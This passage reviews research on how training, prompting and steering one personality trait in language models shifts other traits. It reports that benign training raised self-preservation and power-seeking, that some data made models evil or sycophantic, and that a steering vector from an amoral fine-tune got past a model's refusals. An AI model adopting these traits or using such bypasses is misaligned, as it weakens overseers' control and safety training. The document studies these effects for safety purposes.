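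**Floor and ceiling scores.** A trait near one end of its scale has little room to move further in that direction. According to *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025), post-trained models already tend to be very agreeable and low in neuroticism. Training such a model to be confident can hardly make it less anxious, but training it to be anxious can easily make it less confident. Researchers can get around this by lowering confidence and seeing whether anxiety rises, or by adding questions on which the original model scores nearer the middle.

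Hunter and colleagues excluded forecasts smaller than 0.1 when more than half of trait A's original scores were within five points of either end of the scale. This removes cases where the end of the scale hid almost all of an effect, but not cases where it hid only part of one.

**Drift and unequal on-target effects.** Two directions can also look unequal because one trait drifts more or because one run changed its target more. A single formula corrects for both:

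corrected effect = [S(A→B) − D(B)] / [S(A→A) − D(A)]

In this invented example, the correction removes the whole asymmetry.

| | Effect of warmth on sycophancy | Effect of sycophancy on warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Measured spillover | +0.9 | +0.2 |
| Drift in the measured trait | +0.5 | 0.0 |
| Spillover minus drift | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| On-target effect minus drift | +2.0 | +1.0 |
| Corrected effect | 0.2 | 0.2 |

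Dividing by the on-target effect works badly when that effect is small. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) describes a hallucination vector that was applied during fine-tuning to keep a model from learning to make things up. The vector affected refusals more than hallucination, so dividing by the small change in hallucination would exaggerate the effect on refusals. A more reliable method is to train each trait to several strengths and compare the two directions at the same on-target effect.

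Hunter and colleagues divide each trait's shift by σ, which is larger for a trait that varies widely across the elicited versions of a model, so that trait's shifts look smaller. Calculating σ from the original model alone would avoid this, but some traits would still be more sensitive than others. In the steering matrix, which behaviour was measured alone explained 34% to 49% of the variation in the size of side effects, while which behaviour was steered alone explained 5% to 15%.

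With three traits, an experimenter can test for asymmetry without choosing a scale. If the only differences are in scale or on-target strength, then after subtracting drift,

S(A→B) × S(B→C) × S(C→A) = S(A→C) × S(C→B) × S(B→A)

Each product includes every trait once as the trait elicited and once as the trait measured, so the scale factors cancel. For example, 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 and 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 both equal 0.12, so differences in scale could explain why all three pairs are unequal. Clearly different products would point to a real asymmetry, but the test needs large effects because small effects have large relative errors, which compound when the effects are multiplied.

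In personality research, a broad trait and a narrow one can appear less related than they are. *The Relation of Personality and Intelligence* explains this with the Brunswik symmetry principle, which holds that a correlation comes out too low when the two measures differ in generality. In training experiments, a mismatch in breadth can also mean that training one trait changes the other more than the reverse.

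Honesty-humility and narcissism may appear to affect each other unequally because honesty-humility is the broader trait. In personality research, it covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and lack of greed, and narcissism is most directly opposed to modesty. Training a model for honesty-humility would include training it for modesty, and so reduce narcissism. But if narcissism training lowered only modesty, by 0.6, the average of the four equally weighted parts would fall by just 0.15. Researchers can avoid this problem by scoring the parts separately and comparing narcissism with modesty alone.

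### From a matrix to a directed graph

In a directed graph of traits, an arrow from A to B means that changing A directly changes B. Hunter and colleagues describe spitefulness as downstream of the other dark traits, but a trait that changes others without being changed by them would be upstream in such a graph. One spillover matrix is not enough evidence to draw an arrow in either direction with confidence.

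Experimenters would first need to repeat each run with several random seeds. They should also vary the training examples, because new seeds don't remove a bias in the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained models to be misaligned and then aligned again. The models seemed to regain alignment quickly, but most of that speed disappeared once the researchers controlled for answer length.

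An experiment would also need to test each trait at several strengths, to check that its effects grow steadily. Ong and colleagues steered each behaviour at five strengths, wrote four answers per prompt at each strength, and fitted a line to the scores. The line usually fit adequately, but tests detected curvature in 12% to 23% of cases, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Where the response is curved, two traits can appear to affect each other unequally just because the experimenter pushed one further than the other.

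Lowering a trait isn't always the reverse of raising it, so it needs to be tested separately. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that text became incoherent sooner when steering amplified a trait than when it suppressed one. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports that answers became more consistent with steering towards the high end of a trait and less consistent with steering towards the low end.

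Training each of 24 traits in both directions, at three strengths and with three seeds, would take 432 runs per model and method instead of 24. The resulting matrix would still show total effects, some of which would pass through other traits.

Suppose one unit of warmth training raises sycophancy by 0.4 and harmful compliance by 0.3, and one unit of sycophancy training raises harmful compliance by 0.5. The path through sycophancy then accounts for 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 of the 0.3 rise in harmful compliance. The remaining 0.1 is either a direct effect of warmth or an effect through an unmeasured trait. This calculation assumes that effects add up and that sycophancy has the same consequences whether it is trained directly or is a by-product of training another trait.

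A more direct test would raise warmth while keeping sycophancy at its original level, for example by choosing warm answers that don't flatter or by adding a second adapter to cancel any change in sycophancy. If compliance still rose, sycophancy could not be the only way warmth affects it. But holding a trait fixed is difficult. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* removes the overlap between steering vectors before using them together, but the traits still interfere with each other.

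Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, built directed graphs of 17 values, including resilience and social cynicism, for two small models. They assigned each model different roles, amplified individual features of its activations, and recorded its answers to a values questionnaire under 2,525 combinations of role and feature. To build the graphs, they used the Peter-Clark algorithm, which removes the link between two values if they are unrelated once other values are held constant, then uses the pattern of remaining links to infer the direction of some of them.

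The graphs predicted some side effects in new roles and on new questions. When amplifying a feature changed one of Llama3-8B-IT's values, the values downstream of it in the graph changed 74% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. The gap was smaller when Gemma-2B-IT was given different roles (69% and 56%). Kang and colleagues suggest that some expected changes didn't appear because effects weaken along a path or because other steered values counteract them.

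These results are weak evidence that the arrows are causal. The algorithm normally assumes that no unmeasured factor affects several values at once, and drift could be such a factor. It also rules out loops, so it can't represent two values that influence each other. The interventions were also broad. Giving Gemma a role changed 14.6 of the 17 values on average, so it's hard to tell which value caused the others to change. The accuracy figures also count any change as a success, even if the value moved opposite to the expected direction.

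## How prompting, training and steering differ in their side effects

Adding a trait through a system prompt takes little effort, so a developer might use a prompt to predict how training that trait would change a model's other traits. This works only if prompting and training have similar side effects.

### How well one method predicts another

Hunter and colleagues compared spillover from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with spillover from other methods that target the same traits. Each number below is a rank correlation across the cells of the matrices.

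| Source of the forecast | Correlation with SFT spillover |
|---|---|
| SFT on the other two models | 0.71 |
| In-context examples, base model | 0.67 |
| System prompt, same model | 0.58 |
| GRPO, same model | 0.42 |
| In-context examples, post-trained model | 0.16 |

A system prompt accounts for about a third of the variation in the rankings, and GRPO for less than a fifth. Fine-tuning a different model predicts the rankings better than either. Similarly, GRPO on the other models predicted the side effects of GRPO on a given model better (0.63) than a system prompt on the same model did (0.52). System prompts had the most consistent side effects from model to model (0.83), and in-context examples had the least consistent (0.54).

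The 0.71 doesn't prove that SFT itself produces a distinct pattern of side effects. All three models trained on the same fifty answers per trait, so any quirk in those answers would show up in all three matrices. Drift contributes too, since a forecast from drift alone reached 0.58. Repeating the matrix with answers from a different guide model would help separate the effects of SFT from the effects of the answers.

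The gap between 0.67 and 0.16 for in-context examples is the oddest result. Some of it may be noise, because weak effects are harder to measure and the examples failed to raise six of the 24 traits in the post-trained model, compared with two in the base model. A more speculative explanation is that a base model has little besides the examples from which to infer who is speaking, while a post-trained model already has a consistent way of responding.

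### What each method feeds the model

A system prompt describes the trait, and the model fills in the rest from what it associates with that description. SFT trains the model on fifty finished answers, which also have their own length, tone and vocabulary. The Qwen models made one pass through these answers in batches of eight, or about seven updates. Nemotron needed three passes because one had no measurable effect. GRPO trains the model on answers it writes itself, using only the judge's scores.

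The side effects of SFT correlate more strongly with those of prompting (0.58) than the side effects of GRPO do (0.52). This doesn't fit the explanation that SFT passes on the guide model's style while prompts and GRPO bring out the model's own associations, because GRPO should then resemble prompting more than SFT does. One possible reason is that the test files for each trait include a system prompt that elicits it. If the guide model wrote its answers under that prompt, SFT partly teaches a model to behave as another model does when prompted. No experiment has isolated any of these causes.

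System prompts and GRPO raised neuroticism in every model where Hunter and colleagues tried them, but in-context examples and SFT did not raise it in any model. In-context examples and SFT both use the example answers, which are the most likely cause of the failure because they may not have been very neurotic. A system prompt did not raise compliance with harmful requests in either post-trained model, but SFT and GRPO raised it in both, so a developer who tested only prompts would have missed how easily training can change it.

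Hunter and colleagues treat the differences between methods as evidence against a strong form of the persona selection model, in which raising a trait just selects a character who has it. If that were true, the method shouldn't matter much. A defender could reply that the methods give different evidence about the character. Fifty spiteful answers suggest a spiteful speaker, while an instruction to be spiteful may suggest an obedient speaker playing a part. This reply is reasonable, but it could explain almost any difference between methods unless somebody uses it to predict one in advance.

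### The same constitutions as prompts

*Side Effects of Character Training* also used its 11 constitutions as system prompts for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct without character training, which allows a direct comparison. The prompts worked well for humour, nonchalance, poeticism and sarcasm, but had much less effect for the loving, mathematical and misalignment constitutions. The mathematical prompt lowered the model's mathematical score by 26 Elo points, while training on the same text raised it by 223. This difference is large, but small differences between the prompting and training scores mean little because the two sets of scores come from different groups of models.

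Goodness held up better under prompting than under training. Training on any of the other ten constitutions reduced it, but several of the other prompts raised it, including the misalignment prompt. In one dilemma, another AI asks for help passing off altered training records as normal. The model had been instructed to be subtly harmful, but it proposed a transparent review process instead. The instruction to misbehave apparently brought out behavior from its earlier safety training.

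The link between sarcasm and misalignment also disappeared with prompting. The study attributes this to judges seeing the prompted sarcasm as an obvious performance. In its one published example, the model is asked about a smart-home AI that secretly collects a dying user's health data. The model jokes about the house becoming a five-star hospice but advises shutting the collection down. The trained model's sarcasm often took the form of mock approval for the bad option, which is easier to mistake for real approval.

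A further experiment combined the methods. The researchers took models trained on the loving, sarcasm and misalignment constitutions, gave each model each of the three constitutions as a prompt, and rated all nine combinations. They then asked how much of the variation in scores came from the training and how much from the prompt:

training share = SS_train / (SS_train + SS_prompt)

SS_train measures how far the average scores of the three trained models lie from the overall average, and SS_prompt does the same for the three prompts.

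| Constitution used for rating | Share from training | Share from prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All three together | 78.5% | 21.5% |
| Misalignment | 42.6% | 57.4% |
| Sarcasm | 71.2% | 28.8% |
| Loving | 95.2% | 4.8% |

The study concludes that a loving character resists harmful prompts, while prompting can correct a misaligned one. The loving prompt did undo most of the misaligned model's bad traits. But the percentages support the conclusion less strongly than they seem to, because each row describes scores on one constitution across all nine combinations, not the stability of one trained model.

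The formula also leaves out interactions, where a prompt affects one trained model more than another. Suppose the loving prompt lowered the misaligned model's score by 100 points and no prompt had any other effect. Half of the variation would then be interaction, which the formula would omit, and the rest would be split equally between prompt and training. A developer needs to know the interaction to tell whether a prompt can repair a particular model.

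### Persona vectors

Persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits, let researchers look for side effects inside the model. Anthropic automated the method of computing them by subtracting average activations, so that it needs only a trait's name and description. *PERSONA* used this pipeline with five pairs of opposing system prompts and forty questions per trait, half for computing the vector and half for testing it. The effect of steering depends heavily on the layer where it is applied. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same steering strength produced a carelessness score of 84 out of 100 at layer 20, but only 16 at layer 15 and 18 at layer 25.

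Some of these directions exist before post-training. According to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), vectors taken from early pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B still steered the post-trained model.

A persona vector can also show which way a set of training answers will push a model. The measure, called the projection difference, compares each training answer with the answer the model would have given anyway:

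projection difference = average of [h(training answer) − h(model's own answer)] · v

Here h is the average activation over an answer, and v is the persona vector scaled to length 1. In an invented example with only two activations, v is (0.6, 0.8), and h is (3, 2) for the training answer and (1, 1) for the model's own answer. Subtracting the second h from the first gives (2, 1), and the projection of that difference onto v is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. A positive projection means training should strengthen the trait.

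Anthropic tested this on datasets that induce bad traits. One of them, made up of wrong answers to maths problems, made models more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to invent facts. The projections predicted well which dataset would induce which trait. In a collection of real chatbot conversations, training on the samples with the highest projection for a trait raised that trait more than training on random samples did, and training on those with the lowest projection usually had the opposite effect. This was still true after a language model had filtered out samples that openly showed the trait. Some requests for romantic role-play activated the sycophancy vector, though few people would have flagged them as flattery.

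The method can project the same fifty answers onto every trait's vector, so it could in principle forecast a whole row of an SFT matrix. It is less useful for GRPO, because the answers don't exist until training begins.

Persona vectors also give some independent evidence that imitation has broader side effects than reinforcement learning. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) used one fixed model to read replies from differently trained models, then projected the fixed model's activations onto seven persona vectors and a vector for the default assistant character. Models trained by online reinforcement learning stayed within about 0.3 of the starting point on every trait, while imitation caused large shifts. These shifts are in how the fixed model represents the replies, and may not match how a judge would rate the behaviour.

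### Does removing overlap remove spillover?

If two traits affect each other because their vectors point in similar directions, making the vectors perpendicular should stop it. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, tested this with the Big Five on Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B. Their strictest method adjusts all five vectors together until every pair is perpendicular. The figures below are for Llama after that adjustment. Each is the judge's score (from 1 to 5) under positive steering minus its score under negative steering.

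| Trait steered | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 3.67 | 2.78 | 2.44 | −3.11 | 2.89 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.56 | 2.89 | −1.11 | −2.00 | 1.44 |
| Extraversion | 1.25 | −0.38 | 3.00 | −2.50 | 1.88 |
| Neuroticism | −3.13 | −2.50 | −1.63 | 3.25 | −1.38 |
| Openness | 2.70 | 1.90 | 3.00 | −3.00 | 2.90 |

On average, the other traits moved 69% as far as the target trait. Steering openness changed neuroticism and extraversion slightly more than openness itself. The adjustment barely helped, reducing the largest side effect of steering openness from 3.5 points to 3.0. It also made the text less fluent.

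Removing overlap one vector at a time worked worse, because the result depends on the order of the vectors. With this method, Llama's conscientiousness vector lowered conscientiousness by 3 points.

The sizes of these side effects may be unreliable, because the judge seems to have scored all five traits on the same eight to ten answers, written in reply to questions about only one of them. All the figures in the openness row are multiples of a tenth, those in the conscientiousness and agreeableness rows are multiples of a ninth, and the rest are multiples of an eighth, which matches the number of questions the standard Big Five questionnaire has for the trait being steered. An answer about being talkative at parties gives little evidence about neuroticism, so a judge that has to score neuroticism from it may rely on a general impression.

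*PERSONA* reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It varied compassion steering in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct while holding extraversion steering constant. Each unit of compassion steering moved agreeableness by 5.3 points out of 100 and extraversion by 0.6, a ratio of 8.8 to 1. In the Llama matrix above, steering agreeableness moved extraversion two-thirds as far as it moved agreeableness. The studies differ in model, questions, steering strength and scale, so each could be right about its own setting. But *PERSONA* tested very few pairs this way, and agreeableness started at about 91, which left little room for the target effect to show.

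Some of the trait vectors in *PERSONA* point in similar directions. The vectors for calm and dependable have a cosine of 0.75, and those for outgoing and careless have a cosine of 0.64 (1 means the same direction, 0 perpendicular and −1 opposite). *PERSONA* attributes this similarity to stereotypes in the training text.

The 67-behaviour matrix of Ong and colleagues provides broader evidence of substantial spillover. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs they tested had a significant side effect, typically 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. Random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007, so merely disturbing the network doesn't explain the side effects. The angle between vectors predicted these effects poorly. A low cosine with the model's refusal direction is a common safety check, but it did not indicate that steering would leave refusals unchanged.

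A likely reason is that the angle describes two vectors at the layer where the experimenter adds them, while behaviour depends on how the later layers process the result. Because those layers are nonlinear, perpendicular vectors can still have overlapping effects.

### The directions that fine-tuning leaves behind

Hunter and colleagues looked for the same kind of structure in fine-tuned models, using an earlier set of 24 traits and an older model, Qwen3-8B-Base. For each trait, they ran fifty neutral prompts through the fine-tuned model and the original, and took the average difference in activations at layer 31 as the trait's direction.

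All 276 pairs of directions had positive cosines, from 0.09 to 0.84, even when the two traits moved in opposite ways in behaviour. This is mostly because all the fine-tuned models share a common shift, which made up about 52% of each direction's length. That shift alone would give two otherwise unrelated directions a cosine of about 0.27 (0.52 squared).

Even after the common shift was removed, traits that opposed each other in behaviour, such as caring about humans and acquiring resources, were no more opposed in the activations than random pairs (p = 0.68). Of six groups of traits that Hunter and colleagues had found in behaviour, only the empathy group appeared in the activations more clearly than expected by chance.

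This could mean that the geometry of fine-tuning is largely unrelated to spillover. But neutral prompts may not elicit greed or kindness, in which case the activations would mostly reflect a change of style. Repeating the measurement on prompts that elicit these traits would be a fairer test.

### Steering two traits at once

When a developer steers a model towards two traits at once, each vector may weaken the other's effect. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) steered Qwen3-8B towards all 171 pairs of 19 traits. The paper distinguished traits that the model shows strongly by default from latent traits, which appear only with steering. It called a pair constructive if both traits stayed strong, dominant if one stayed strong while the other lost more than 20 points out of 100, and destructive if both lost more than 20.

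| Traits in the pair | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both default | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One default, one latent | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| Both latent | 35 | 45 | 40 |
| All pairs | 64 | 67 | 40 |

All 40 destructive pairs combined two latent traits. Zeng and colleagues describe default traits as anchors. A simpler reading is that a default trait doesn't depend on its vector, so it can persist even when the vector stops working. Only three of the 19 traits were defaults, so the pattern is less general than it might seem from the 171 pairs.

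The steering was also very strong, with each vector at the highest strength the researchers had tried for a single trait, so a pair disturbed the model much more than either vector alone. They didn't pair a trait with a random vector of the same size, which would have shown how much of the damage came from the extra strength. At a lower strength, *PERSONA* found that effects added up. Steering towards inventiveness raised carelessness by 0.7 points, steering towards nervousness raised it by 7.7, and doing both raised it by 8.4.

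In *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) also found that simply adding several trait vectors made them interfere with each other. Their remedy, Sequential Adaptive Steering, makes the vectors perpendicular one after another. Because the conscientiousness vector in Llama had a reversed effect, anyone using such a method should check that each adjusted vector still raises its own trait.

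### Steering compared with prompting

The broadest comparison of the methods favours prompting. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods, including prompting, LoRA adapters and full fine-tuning, on Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. No steering method produced the target more strongly than the main prompting method without also causing more side effects overall. Stronger steering generally caused larger side effects, and trained interventions did better than those computed only by averaging activations.

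The targets were 500 assorted concepts, and the side effects were losses in fluency, ability, safety and reliability. The result therefore shows that steering reduces general quality more, but not that it shifts more personality traits. Nobody has yet used the same tests on the same model to measure how changing each trait through prompting, fine-tuning and steering affects every other trait.

Steering can also affect safety through traits that seem harmless. In *PERSONA*, 25.3% of harmful prompts succeeded against the unsteered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Steering towards inventiveness raised the rate to 29.8%, and steering towards its opposite, a preference for routine, lowered it to 20.5%. Steering towards self-interest, which sounds more dangerous, left the rate almost unchanged at 25.9%, probably because the vector hardly made the model more self-interested.

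When a prompt and a steering vector conflict, the prompt may have the stronger effect. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports that explicit descriptions of a personality in the prompt consistently overrode Big Five steering. Yet steering can sometimes produce behaviour that prompting can't. The open-weight model gpt-oss-20b refused to write examples of evil answers, so Zeng and colleagues could not compute a vector from its answers. They computed one from a version that someone else had fine-tuned to be amoral and added it to the original model, whose average evil score then reached 62 out of 100. The steered model still refused in some cases, where its written reasoning began to move towards harmful content, identified it as harmful and changed direction.

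## Whether spillover follows human personality and the meaning of traits

The side effects of raising a trait depend on the method, but some traits, such as narcissism and power-seeking, still tend to move together when the results of all four methods are combined. People high in one of these two traits tend to be high in the other, and the two words overlap in meaning, so either fact could explain the link in a model.

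### Meaning, personality and belief

Two traits can be associated because the words for them have related meanings, because the traits vary together across people (honesty-humility and narcissism correlate at about −0.40), or only because people believe they go together. Psychologists call such beliefs an implicit personality theory.

Raters rely more on such beliefs when they know little about a person. *Asymmetry in Judgments of Personality* found that Big Five traits, apart from extraversion, were more closely related when people rated their peers than when they rated themselves.

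The anthropologists Richard Shweder and Roy D'Andrade went further and argued that personality traits are largely a fiction. They reviewed seven studies in which observers recorded people's behaviour as it happened and later rated the same people from memory. The correlations between remembered traits closely followed how similar the trait words were in meaning (0.75 on average), while the correlations between recorded behaviours followed it much less closely (0.26). Shweder and D'Andrade concluded that raters fill gaps in their memory with the meanings of words, a claim known as the systematic distortion hypothesis.

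Romer and Revelle (1984), in *Personality Traits*, blamed the way the observers had recorded behaviour. An observer who records a remark as "advise" usually leaves "suggest" blank, so two nearly identical behaviours look unrelated. To test this, they gave eight graduate students 32 descriptions of eight fictional men, such as "Rick was self-confident at the meeting". Four students picked the one trait that best fitted each description, and the other four rated each description on all eight traits. All the students later rated the men from memory. The figures are average correlations between the patterns.

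| Patterns compared | One trait picked | All traits rated |
|---|---|---|
| Word meaning and immediate record | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Word meaning and memory | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Immediate record and memory | 0.45 | 0.91 |

The apparent distortion of memory disappeared when the students used the same kind of rating both times. This result is a good reason to doubt Shweder and D'Andrade's evidence, but it doesn't show that real people's traits go together, because Romer and Revelle made each fictional man act out a single trait, so the descriptions already followed the meanings of the words.

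LLM judges also rate traits on a scale, so traits with overlapping meanings will appear linked in a spillover matrix even if the judges make no mistakes. Semin and Greenslade, in *Differential Contributions of Linguistic Factors to Memory-Based Ratings*, proposed that similarity of meaning affects ratings on trait adjectives but not on verbs that describe behaviour. If so, asking a judge whether the model insulted the user should be less prone to this problem than asking how unkind it was.

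*Why Do Judgments on Different Person-Descriptive Attributes Correlate With One Another?* (Leising, Borgstede and colleagues, 2025) gives five possible explanations for correlated ratings: the traits overlap in meaning, they have a common cause, one affects the other, the rater likes the person, or the rater tends to give high scores. A constant tendency to give high scores cancels out of a before-and-after comparison, but the other four explanations can all apply to spillover.

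People infer more about someone from some acts than from their opposites. In 1979, the psychologists Glenn Reeder and Marilynn Brewer attributed this to beliefs about what each kind of person is able or willing to do. People expect an honest person never to steal, but they think a thief can behave honestly most of the time, so they infer more about character from one theft than from one honest act. For ability, they infer more from a good performance, because a strong chess player can play a bad game but a weak one can hardly play a brilliant one.

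If a model judged characters in this way, training on bad behaviour should generally have wider effects than training on good behaviour. Spitefulness fits this, but honesty-humility doesn't, because it affected narcissism more than narcissism affected it.

### A forecast from human personality

Hunter and colleagues tested whether correlations between traits in people predict spillover in models. They matched their traits to the nearest human traits from the Big Five, HEXACO (a six-trait model that includes honesty-humility) and the "dark" traits, such as narcissism and Machiavellianism. A written specification listed 27 pairs of traits with the human evidence for each.

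Claude Opus 5.5 used this to fill in the whole matrix. It gave each trait a set of loadings, numbers for how strongly the trait reflects each of six broad factors, such as empathy or rule-following. The predicted spillover was

predicted S(A→B) = 0.8 × cos(ℓ_A, ℓ_B) × r_A × r_B

Here ℓ_A and ℓ_B are the two traits' loadings, and r is each trait's weight, which is below 1 if the trait has only a weak human counterpart. For example, a cosine of 0.5 and weights of 1 and 0.6 give a prediction of 0.24.

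The forecast's rank correlation with the measured SFT spillover was 0.32 overall and 0.41 on the 58 cells for the trait pairs most strongly correlated in people. The three models' own matrices correlated with each other at 0.69 on average. Hunter and colleagues conclude that human psychology captures roughly half of the predictable signal.

That is generous. If the models' agreement comes from one shared pattern, a perfect forecast of it would correlate with any single model at about 0.83, the square root of 0.69. A correlation of 0.32 then accounts for only about 15% of the variation in the shared pattern. But the pattern includes drift, which no theory about related traits could be expected to predict, so subtracting the column means before scoring the forecast would be a fairer test.

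The forecast also draws on more than human personality. The specification links honesty-humility to resource acquisition because lack of greed is part of what honesty-humility means. It links self-preservation to power-seeking partly through instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals would all find survival and power useful. Claude chose the loadings, so most cells contain a language model's opinion of which traits go together, which is closer to an implicit personality theory than to a measurement. Claude did about as well when it had no theory to follow.

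### Where the forecast fails

The forecast failed most clearly for cooperation training, which was expected to make models more agreeable and caring, less punitive, and less willing to help with harm. All four traits moved the other way, and the predicted effects of cooperation training correlated with the observed effects at −0.44.

Drift may account for part of this. Cooperation training lowered care for the user only about half as much as the average SFT run on Qwen3.5-9B did, so it may have protected care compared with other training, as human psychology would suggest. Drift doesn't explain why the forecast for harmful compliance failed. It is also unclear how much we can conclude about human personality from this failure, because none of the 27 listed pairs includes cooperation, so Claude had to work out the predictions for it from its own loadings.

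The forecast also did badly on traits that personality research rarely measures. These are its correlations with spillover onto particular traits:

| Measured trait | Correlation with forecast |
|---|---|
| Self-preservation | −0.14 |
| Weighing probabilities against payoffs | 0.12 |
| Caring about aesthetics | 0.17 |
| Procedural fidelity | 0.18 |
| Narcissism, power-seeking, harmful compliance, claiming superintelligence | 0.49 to 0.71 |

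Claiming superintelligence has no exact human equivalent either, but the specification compared it to people overrating their own intelligence, which was apparently close enough. The gap for self-preservation is more worrying because benign training raised self-preservation more often than any other malevolent trait.

The forecast missed some large effects. For example, certainty training sharply lowered agreeableness, but the forecast predicted almost no change, and none of the listed pairs includes certainty. Where the forecast predicted a sizeable effect (at least 0.25), the measured effect was typically 63% as large.

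The formula also predicts the same effect of trait A on trait B as of B on A, so it can't reproduce effects that run only one way. It predicted the effects of spitefulness training well (0.63), but its predictions of what would raise or lower spitefulness were worse than having no prediction (−0.26).

### Three factors in the trained models

Hunter and colleagues applied factor analysis to the 19 traits with the clearest links to human psychology. Factor analysis is a method for finding a few underlying dimensions, called factors, that would explain why many scores rise and fall together. Unlike a forecast, it doesn't start with a theory to check against the data.

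Each row of data was a version of a model with one trait raised or lowered, whereas in personality research each row is usually a person. There were 73 to 89 versions of each of the three models. Hunter and colleagues first subtracted each method's average, which removes much of the drift. Three factors accounted for about half of the variance. A loading close to 1 or −1 means that a trait follows the factor closely.

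| Factor | Traits and loadings |
|---|---|
| 1 | Narcissism 0.86, claiming superintelligence 0.85, risk-taking 0.83, power-seeking 0.81, sycophancy 0.73, claiming sentience 0.54, resource acquisition 0.51 |
| 2 | Agreeableness 0.88, caring about the user 0.83, caring about animals 0.59, virtue ethics 0.50, neuroticism −0.43, spitefulness −0.44, punitiveness −0.68 |
| 3 | Honesty-humility 0.92, cooperation 0.78, deontological ethics 0.75 |

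Self-preservation and utilitarian ethics didn't belong clearly to any factor.

To check whether the factors recur, Hunter and colleagues compared each model's loadings with the average of the other two models', using Tucker's congruence coefficient:

φ = Σ aᵢbᵢ / √(Σ aᵢ² × Σ bᵢ²)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are trait i's loadings in the two sets. Identical patterns score 1, and researchers usually treat two factors as the same if they score 0.85 or more. All three factors scored at least 0.92 in every model, while shuffled data reached 0.58 only 5% of the time.

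This is strong evidence that the pattern isn't chance, but some of it may come from the materials, because all three models learned from the same example answers and were scored by the same judge. A halo effect in the judge's scores would help produce something like the second factor in all three models. The number of factors is also less certain than their content. A standard test supported three factors for the two Qwen models and four for Nemotron, but only one or two when the analysis included only the SFT runs that raised a trait.

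The models' factors partly resemble human personality. Narcissism, power-seeking and resource acquisition go together, much as the dark traits do in people, and honesty-humility is separate from agreeableness, as in the HEXACO model of human personality. But spitefulness, which belongs with the dark traits in people, is mainly a lack of agreeableness in the models. Honesty-humility, which is close to the opposite of the dark traits in people, has its own factor. The method somewhat exaggerates these separations because it forces the factors to be uncorrelated.

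The analysis couldn't have found the Big Five even if the models had them, because its 19 traits don't include extraversion, conscientiousness or openness. The other two, agreeableness and neuroticism, are separate dimensions in the Big Five, but here neuroticism falls weakly on the negative side of the agreeableness factor.

The first factor is also evidence that spillover doesn't depend only on what the traits mean. Risk-taking follows this factor almost as closely as narcissism does, even though the definition of risk-taking doesn't imply self-importance. Risk-takers tend to be more narcissistic in real life, but boastful gamblers are also common characters in writing, so we can't tell from this pair of traits whether the models learned how real people behave or how authors tend to write characters.

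Flattery in people can come from kindness or from manipulation, but sycophancy in the models was associated with narcissism and grand claims, not with caring about the user. This may be because sycophantic and grandiose answers share an overenthusiastic style.

### Factors without human trait names

Hunter and colleagues chose traits that already had human names, so their factors could only be combinations of those. *Persona Cartography* instead looked for the ways a single model varies from one conversation to the next. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct held 2,500 conversations of 15 turns each with simulated users. The conversations paired 25 user personality types with 100 scenarios. After each one, the model answered 72 questions with two options each.

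Factor analysis of the answers gave four dimensions, which the researchers named tone, initiative, didacticism (a tendency to lecture) and epistemic caution. These describe a style of assistance more than a moral character, and none closely matches a Big Five trait. The dimensions were fairly consistent within the model but only partly recurred in other models.

The two sets of factors are compatible, because one describes which traits change together when somebody deliberately changes a model, and the other describes how an unchanged model adapts to its situation. An assistant might become more talkative or cautious many times a day without becoming spiteful. The 72 questions also limited what the analysis could find, and the model's answers about itself may not match its behaviour.

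Baines and colleagues then trained one adapter to raise initiative and another to lower it. The first worked well, while the second was weaker and less specific. Both reduced epistemic caution, which suggests that some of this drop came from the training itself and not from initiative.

### Values that support or oppose each other

Research on values makes more exact predictions than research on traits. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged ten basic values in a circle, in this order: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism (concern for all people and nature), benevolence (care for people close to oneself), tradition, conformity and security, which is next to power. Neighbouring values serve similar motives, and opposite ones conflict. Power and achievement oppose universalism and benevolence, while stimulation and self-direction oppose tradition, conformity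 and security. Studies of more than 200 samples from over 70 countries support this arrangement.

Most of those studies are correlational, but Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues (2009), in *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values*, changed one value and measured the effect on others. Their work is therefore a closer human parallel to a spillover matrix than a table of personality correlations is. In their first experiment, they gave people feedback that made them dissatisfied with how well they lived up to certain values. People then rated compatible values as more important and opposing values as less important, and their ratings of unrelated values did not change.

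The other four experiments used priming, which brings a value to mind without arguing for it, and measured its effects on judgement or behaviour. Priming achievement made people more successful at a puzzle and less helpful to the experimenter, while priming benevolence had the opposite effects. Priming security made people tidier and less curious, and priming self-direction did the opposite.

The priming results may be unreliable. The puzzle experiment builds on a widely cited finding that priming people with achievement words improves their performance. Harris, Coburn and colleagues tried to repeat that finding, and their first attempt, with 98 people, found no effect. The first experiment by Maio and colleagues didn't use priming, so it is better evidence that changing one value in a person also changes others around the circle.

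### The circle in GPT-4o

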